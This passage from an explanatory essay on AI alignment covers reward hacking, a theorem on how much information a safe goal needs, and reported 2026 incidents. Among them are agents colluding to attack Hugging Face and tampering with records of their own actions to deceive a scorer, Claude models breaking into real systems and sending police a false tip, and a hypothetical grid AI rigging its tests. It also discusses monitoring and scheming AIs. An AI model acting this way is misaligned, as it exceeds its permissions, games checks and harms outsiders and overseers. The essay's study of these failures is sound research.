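Harm can also begin almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a 476-step run that trained a model in legal reasoning against a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose while the number of correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

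This result is a reason to be cautious about relying on typicality. At step 45, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the original was about 0.007, so by this measure the model had hardly changed. A small average change can still do a lot of damage if it affects the few words that decide whether an answer is right.

*Whether or Where?* proposes a way to detect problems before drawing too many answers. Researchers rank a pool of answers by score and check their true quality at each rank. If quality falls among the highest-ranked answers, drawing more answers is likely to make the results worse. This method requires a way to measure true quality, such as known solutions to mathematics problems, but people can't check a sample of futures in the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also notes that scorers with more capacity to reason are not necessarily harder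 to exploit, so developers can't count on a better scorer to solve the problem.

### How much information a safe goal needs

Picking the best of 8,192 answers is a weak search compared with what a superintelligence might do. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied the extreme case, in which an AI knows how the world works and finds the plan that scores highest on its goal. They asked how much information about what people want the goal would need to contain for this to be safe.

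The theorem concerns goals that score outcomes and ignore how the AI brings them about. Such goals are attractive because a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The theorem does not cover goals that score actions directly, as in training an AI to imitate people.

Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value is below a safety threshold, which lies somewhere between the values of the outcomes two ignorant systems would produce. The first system is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a random score over camera images. It would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest, and the result might look nothing like the world people know.

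The theorem gives a minimum for the mutual information between the AI's goal and the true one, which is the number of bits the goal contains about what people want. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the AI performs at least as well as the safety threshold *v*, the number of bits is at least

(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*ε*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *ε*))].

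The baseline term *ε* is the average value that results from maximising a goal unrelated to what people want, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The attainability *p* is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. The expression in square brackets grows when good outcomes are rare, and dividing by *p* accounts for uncertainty about which outcomes will be possible.

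A simplified case shows why the two factors multiply. There are a million boxes of possible outcomes, and only the outcomes in one box will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to write the goal before learning which box it is, and the AI will then choose the outcome in that box that the goal ranks highest. To do well on average, the goal must rank a good outcome first in many of the boxes. If knowing which outcomes are good in one box reveals nothing about the others, the designer has to supply new information for each box.

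If the safety threshold is 0.5 and the baseline term is 0.001, the expression in square brackets is about 4 bits. Pointing to something that occurs once in a thousand takes about 10 bits. The goal only has to succeed in about half the boxes, which reduces this to 5, and not having to specify which half saves another bit. If attainability is one in a million, the goal must contain at least 4 million bits about what people want. This is half a megabyte, about as much as the plain text of a novel. If attainability is one in a trillion, the goal must contain about 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes.

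Attainability matters far more than the rarity of good outcomes. Reducing the baseline term from one in a thousand to one in a billion raises the 4 bits to only about 14, whereas reducing attainability by the same factor of a million makes the total a million times larger.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so the software still passes the tests. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

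They estimate that describing a single outcome for such an AI, including all its future data and records, might take terabytes. Because any particular outcome is very unlikely to be attainable, the designer might need to list millions or billions of safe ones, which they conclude would take a prohibitive amount of data.

### Whether human text could supply that much

A designer who wrote a goal by hand, or trained it only on human comparisons, would struggle even with the smaller number. Each choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons can't supply 4 million bits. An optimist would reply that most of a language model's information about people comes from pretraining.

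The small models in Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiment were trained on about 550 billion tokens. If one token in 100,000 supplied a bit of information about what people want, that text would supply 5.5 million bits, more than the 4 million in the first case. Even at one bit per token, it would supply far fewer than 4 trillion. To reach 4 trillion, a body of text thirty times as large would have to supply a new bit about human values roughly every four tokens, although much of it would be repetitive or about something else.

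The model also has to store the information. Each of those models has 6.9 billion parameters of 16 bits each, so it can hold about 110 billion bits, including everything else it has learned, such as grammar and geography. Storing 4 trillion bits would take at least 250 billion such parameters, even if they stored nothing else.

Human text could therefore plausibly supply enough information in the first case but not in the second. Even enough bits may not be the right ones, because this arithmetic only compares quantities. A model could learn millions of facts about which jokes people enjoy without learning whether a wax figure counts as a person.

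Nobody has measured attainability for the real world, and its value depends on what counts as one outcome. If an outcome includes the position of every grain of dust, the chance of bringing about any particular outcome is far below one in a trillion, and no amount of text would provide enough information. But people rarely care about such details, so how much information a goal needs depends on how far knowledge about one outcome carries over to others.

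### When knowledge about one outcome applies to others

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. But a learned concept connects the values of different outcomes. A model that has learned that people dislike pain can predict that they would dislike many painful outcomes that no text describes. Marklund and colleagues recognise this problem and prove a second theorem, in which all the outcomes in a group have the same value but the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a particular group.

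They argue that this doesn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. The group is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, and the goal needs as much information as before.

The result depends heavily on that extreme assumption. If each outcome instead has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance of reaching at least one in a group of 1,000 is about one in 1,000, and the minimum falls from 4 million bits to about 4,000. In a group of a million, the chance is 63 per cent and the minimum is just over 6 bits. Real groups presumably lie between the extreme assumption and full independence.

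Many ordinary goals seem closer to the easy extreme. A doctor can't choose the exact minute a patient recovers from an infection or the patient's exact temperature at each hour, but can often bring about some outcome in which the patient recovers. If the chance of reaching one of those outcomes is 90 per cent, the minimum is between 4 and 5 bits.

However, the theorem applies only if all the outcomes in a group are equally good. Some outcomes in which the patient recovers are terrible, such as those in which the hospital neglects everyone else to save that patient. Excluding them means dividing the group further by what happens to the other patients, then by whether people remain free, and so on. Ten attributes with ten levels each produce ten billion groups.

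But the values of these groups would not be independent either. If more health is better when people are free, it is probably also better when they are not. Suppose value were a weighted sum of 1,000 attributes. A designer could specify the weights in 20,000 bits, at 20 bits each, however many possible outcomes there are. Real values are not a simple sum, and defining the attributes also takes information. Still, this kind of structure can reduce the information needed far below what the theorems imply, and language models seem to learn much of that structure.

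The theorems also assume that the designer fixes the goal without any information about the world beyond what human values reveal. But human text contains a lot of information about what is possible as well as what is good. A goal built from it could concentrate on outcomes an AI can probably reach, which effectively raises attainability.

These are good reasons to doubt that a safe goal must contain an astronomical amount of information, but they don't show that training will find such a goal. In the case that *From Curiosity to Caution* analyses, the true goal depends on only a few features, so describing it could take very few bits, and the learned scorer already gets those features right. A strong enough search can still produce a bad result by exploiting the scorer's mistakes about other features. More text would help only if it included examples in which these other features varied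 and people's judgements showed that they didn't matter.

### Getting value from an imperfect goal

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information greater than zero, some goal containing no more than that amount leads to better outcomes than an uninformed system would, provided the optimisation pressure is low enough. The proof uses a planner like the one described earlier, in which *λ* sets how far the score can move it from its starting behaviour. It also assumes that some uninformed behaviours can lead to better outcomes than others.

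This is because weak pressure only makes a system slightly more likely to choose options that score higher. If the goal is even slightly better than chance at ranking the system's usual options, the average result improves. Strong pressure would make the system pick whichever option scores highest, and one ranking mistake can then outweigh all the correct ones. In the example with three answers, drawing five was better than drawing one or 1,000.

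The law proves only that such a goal and a safe level of pressure exist. It doesn't imply that every goal has a safe level, and the improvement could be tiny. Developers also have to find the right level, which in the three-answer example requires knowing the true quality of the answers.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that developers could instead keep updating the goal while the AI works. People could give feedback on what they see, and the AI could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Developers then wouldn't have to provide for every possibility in advance, and the theorems, which concern goals fixed at the start, would no longer apply. If engineers noticed before the blackout that the grid AI had loosened the safety limits, they could change its goal and restore the limits, provided the AI let them.

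## How strongly current models optimise

Marklund and colleagues proved that a flawed goal can still do some good if the system pursuing it optimises weakly enough. Pessimists suspect that current models seem safe because they still optimise too weakly for the flaws in their goals to matter.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are more willing to take the models' good behaviour at face value. They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the question. They point out that millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations the training data never covered, yet people rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, since an AI trained to act friendly could have many reasons for doing so. Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office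 might also be planning to poison everyone, but that this is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

People trust cookies from a colleague partly because they have known many colleagues who could have poisoned them and didn't, but nobody has yet known an AI that could have seized power and chose not to.

### Four kinds of strength

An AI agent can optimise strongly or weakly in at least four ways. Capability is how well it does what it attempts. Persistence is how long it keeps trying when it meets an obstacle. Consistency is whether it pursues the same goal across hours and conversations. Breadth is how many kinds of actions it considers, including ones nobody expected.

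A system's skill, its persistence and the range of options it considers can vary separately. A chess program plays better than any human and tries to win every game, but it considers only legal moves, so it will never try to distract its opponent. A fly at a closed window is persistent but keeps trying the same thing. A brilliant, scatterbrained inventor may consider any idea but drop each one within a week.

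Weak optimisation in one respect, such as a narrow search, gives people some protection, but developers can remove it without meaning to. Running many copies of a model makes the search much broader without changing any single copy. Suppose each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of trying some forbidden approach. A developer who runs one copy will probably never see it happen. With 20,000 copies, the chance that at least one tries it is 86 per cent, and if the copies can talk to one another, the rest can then use it too.

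### Grace's pseudo-agents

The argument for catastrophe is usually about a utility maximiser, a system that always takes the action that best serves one fixed ranking of outcomes, given its beliefs. For many such rankings, the system would seek control of nearly everything, since almost any resource could help a little. Grace points out that no physical system can be a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculations are too large. She uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards an outcome without being utility maximisers.

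Pseudo-agents vary enormously in how strongly they optimise. An ordinary thermostat is near one end of the range, and a cleverer one might also open the windows. A system near the other end would keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. People are somewhere in between.

Grace is most interested in "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome much more likely but don't look for new ways to bring it about or change themselves to pursue it more consistently. She imagines a robot that could keep a house tidy for years by following a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". None of these rules leads the robot to think about improving itself, so nothing pushes it to become more like a maximiser.

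Businesses have reasons to want stronger goal pursuit than this. An AI that can work out how to achieve an objective saves people from doing the planning. But an AI that will do anything to reach its objective will also do things its owner hates, and Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favour systems that pursue goals strongly enough to be useful, but not so strongly that the side effects cancel the benefit. That level of goal pursuit is probably still higher than is best for society, because some of the side effects harm people other than the owner.

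An AI with inconsistent preferences also has some reason to fix them, which might make it more like a utility maximiser. Grace gives an example where the fix leaves the preferences inconsistent. An AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to like them equally. It now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences still run in a circle. Grace thinks such failures are probably rarer than successes, but she doesn't know.

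Grace said in 2022 that she didn't know what kind of system training most naturally produces, but guessed that models of the time were closer to the rule-following robot. The agents in the 2026 incidents were very unlike that robot.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program using one specified weakness. The designers estimate that they accidentally made 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises impossible to solve that way.

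OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research.

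The agents were trying to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the exercises required. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got those answers, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to find legitimate solutions. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

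Together the agents were persistent and searched widely, and they reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached. But they weren't simply maximising their own scores. Some risked ruining their own chances by running experiments to give the others information, though in some cases they had little to lose because they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent and did not intend to release. Most or all of the others were GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. These shares don't prove that persistence caused the attack, since they also depend on how many copies of each model OpenAI was running.

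The agents had the relevant human values. Wijk and colleagues found that they realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined it anyway, because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Helping one's peers is also a human value, so the agents' mistake was partly to give loyalty and a passing score more weight than honesty and other people's property.

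The investigators had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. They did not study how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators described the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

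### Claude's actions on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. They worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first concluded that the model had made an honest mistake, but later decided that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. When researchers showed the same evidence to copies of the model without the preceding context, the copies were much more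 likely to recognise a real system.

The researchers also reran the incident from various points with clearer signs that the targets were real. This made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but hardly changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A simple calculation shows two ways to explain this. Suppose the model compares the value *T* of finishing the exercise with *pH*, where *H* is the weight it gives to avoiding harm to real people and *p* is the probability it assigns to the target being real. It should stop once *pH* is greater than *T*. If it judges *p* correctly but stops only when *p* reaches 0.95, then *H* is only about 1.05 times *T*, so the model gives barely more weight to avoiding harm to strangers than to finishing an exercise. But if biased reasoning leads it to assign a probability of only 5 per cent despite strong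 evidence, *H* could be nearly 20 times *T* and the model would still carry on. In that case, the model gives the human value plenty of weight, but its goal of finishing the task distorts its beliefs and so keeps that value from affecting what it does.

The other models Anthropic examined in depth went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, although it kept attacking in most reruns. Both models seem to have given some weight to not harming outsiders, but neither checked carefully enough whether it was harming them.

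Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder incidents outside these exercises, in which models got round restrictions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. For example, models accessed data that should have required a token or payment, and bypassed the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

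In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police an invented tip claiming to remember seeing someone in the area who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

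Claude Haiku 4.5 almost certainly represents lying to murder investigators as wrong, and would probably say so if asked. It may have weighed this against the task, or it may never have considered it. The second possibility would resemble a finding by Chlapanis and colleagues, in whose study models could rate how emotional a word was but seldom mentioned emotion unprompted. The published details don't show which happened. If the model never considered that lying was wrong, the people who have to deal with the false tip are no better off than if it had considered this and given it no weight.

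Models sometimes act on a human value despite an instruction not to. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which Anthropic was about to release a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm and continued after a simulated Anthropic chief executive told it to stop. It also coached an employee on whistleblowing. Anthropic counted this as misaligned behaviour, though many people would admire an employee who did the same.

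### Whether the errors point in the same direction

How much harm an AI does over a long task depends on whether its errors are incoherent or systematic. Suppose each decision moves the outcome one unit in either direction. If the directions are random, the distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so it is typically about 10 units after 100 decisions and 100 units after 10,000. If 55 per cent of the decisions go the same way, the outcome moves 10 units after 100 decisions, which is hard to distinguish from random drift, but 1,000 units after 10,000 decisions, which is about ten times the typical random drift.

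Researchers can test for systematic errors by putting a model in the same situation many times. In Anthropic's simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, which is too often to be an occasional slip. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating that the situation was a simulation. Since this was true, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

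Other figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise 43 times. In nine of the runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model may lapse at random about a fifth of the time, or it may reliably misbehave in circumstances that arise in about a fifth of runs. The attack on Hugging Face also doesn't provide hundreds of independent observations, because the agents persuaded one another to join.

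Mythos 5's reasoning was systematically biased, in that its mistakes tended to favour continuing the task. But a bias towards finishing the current task is different from a goal that lasts across tasks. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of an aim beyond the assigned exercise, of agents working together, or of attempts to avoid oversight. A tendency to seek approval from whoever grades the work, which grew stronger in o3 during training, could be an aim that carries over between tasks. In simulations, Anthropic has also found models acting on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague.

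The claim that current models are safe because they optimise weakly is too broad. The models in these incidents were capable and persistent, and they searched widely enough to find options their developers had overlooked. There is much less evidence that they consistently pursue any single outcome across different tasks, as they would have to do to work towards a long-term goal of their own.

### An AI that doesn't need a perfect goal

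Carlsmith thinks an AI can be safe without having a goal fit for unlimited optimisation. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he accepts for the sake of argument that strongly optimising a slightly wrong long-term goal would produce a nearly worthless world, and that current training methods won't get such a goal exactly right. On those assumptions, current methods are unfit for building what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, one that people could trust to shape the future without ever accepting correction. But Carlsmith doesn't think developers should try to build one. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world, as a bad one would, and the two would differ only in what they did afterwards.

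He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse to "go rogue", for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. This depends more on how an AI judges actions than on which future it prefers. An AI that aimed to minimise the number of lies in the world might tell one lie to prevent five, but an AI with a rule against lying would refuse to tell that lie, even if telling the truth now will lead it to lie five times later.

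Carlsmith expects such rules to tolerate more error than a long-term goal does. A program can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs without having a concept of a cat good enough to produce the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, a person who is strict about honesty rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action. Carlsmith adds that an AI that did search for the action that best fitted a slightly wrong concept of honesty might do something odd, but would have no particular reason to take over the world. An AI pursuing a long-term outcome does have such a reason, because power helps to achieve almost anything.

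He notes that people have argued for the fragility of value, but he has not seen a comparable argument for the fragility of obedience. Such an argument would have to show that an AI whose rules are slightly wrong will probably make a catastrophic bid for power.

Developers can also limit what an AI is able to do, so that safety doesn't depend on its motives being good enough in every situation. For example, after the break-ins, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a program that watches for attempts to escape a test. When the program detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

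### How rules can fail

Carlsmith doesn't think this solves the problem. People will want some AIs to pursue ambitious aims over several years, such as making a company a lot of money, and a rule that gets in the way of the aim gives the AI a reason to look for a way round it. Researchers call the result the "nearest unblocked neighbour". If you stop an AI from lying, it may find a way to take over without saying anything false. Longer lists of forbidden actions don't solve this, because something will be missing from the list. The instructions to Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, forbade it to log in or buy things, but not to submit forms.

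Such gaps become more dangerous when an AI considers more plans. Suppose an AI wants to make money, the most profitable plans are all harmful, and its rules miss one harmful plan in 1,000. If it considers ten harmful plans, there is a 1 per cent chance that one gets through. If it considers 10,000, one almost certainly will, and the AI will choose it because it pays best. The search for profit finds the mistakes in the AI's concept of an acceptable plan, even though the AI isn't trying to maximise that concept. This is why Carlsmith has more hope for AIs of intermediate ability with few dangerous options than for a superintelligence with thousands of ways to take over.

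A rule also needs the right weight. If it is too weak, the AI will break it when enough is at stake. If it is absolute, the AI may become useless. For example, an infinite penalty for lying would rule out nearly every sentence, because nearly every sentence has some tiny chance of being false. Carlsmith therefore favours rules with a large but finite weight. The AI must also not build a second AI that breaks the rules on its behalf.

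Carlsmith says Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction is a better target for now than a sovereign. But they doubt that anyone can build the first kind, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. They also expect an AI to have so many preferences that at least one will be open-ended, meaning that more matter and energy would always help satisfy it.

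Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some reason to seize power, but maybe not enough. A small benefit is enough only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI. If an attempt would be difficult and might fail, the AI's aversion to breaking rules and to failing could outweigh the benefit.

The attack on Hugging Face weakens both halves of this reply. The agents were instructed to use only one method, but hundreds ignored this. The goal of passing an exercise was enough to cause the attack, without an open-ended desire for matter and energy. Still, the incident counts more against the hope that current models follow instructions reliably than against Carlsmith's claim that following instructions takes less precision than having perfect values. To prevent the attack, the agents only needed to give more weight to a restriction they already understood, not to have a complete account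 of human values.

### What present behaviour can predict

Yudkowsky and Soares think that success with current models is weak evidence about later ones. They reason that developers can test and correct an AI before it is powerful enough to defeat humanity, but that after that point it must never try, because it would succeed. Barnett and colleagues object that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They argue that AIs will pass through a similar stage and that developers will be able to see and fix problems, as they did while making language models more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

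The incidents of 2026 support part of this view. AIs became strong enough to do real damage but not to escape correction. People found out, and the next Claude models did better in the replication. Months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had also written that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as getting a high score by illegitimate means.

Improvement of this kind would not reveal an AI that deliberately behaves well until it can win. Suppose one AI refuses every opportunity to seize power and another refuses only the opportunities that would fail. Both refuse in every test where the AI can't succeed, so passing more of these tests doesn't help us tell which kind of AI we have. Carlsmith is very worried about the second kind. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with records of their own actions, but where they explained why, the reason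 they gave was to fool the automated scorer, not people, so this may not be an early case of such behaviour.

If AIs aren't pretending, it matters how much the dangerous situations differ from the ones in training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be constantly in situations unlike any it trained on, because it will have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might keep the difference small. They could test each more capable AI before giving it any chance to go rogue, and also check a random sample of its real work so that the AI couldn't tell which tasks they were watching.

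Even without scheming, a model can have a low overall rate of bad behaviour but a high rate in particular circumstances. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as severe as the four it already knew about, which comprised seven runs. That is about one run in 69 million. Among the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, the rate is about one in 1.3 million. In a simulation of the circumstances that led to the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about four times in five. Anthropic had not predicted this from its tests before release, because none of them included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the targets were real.
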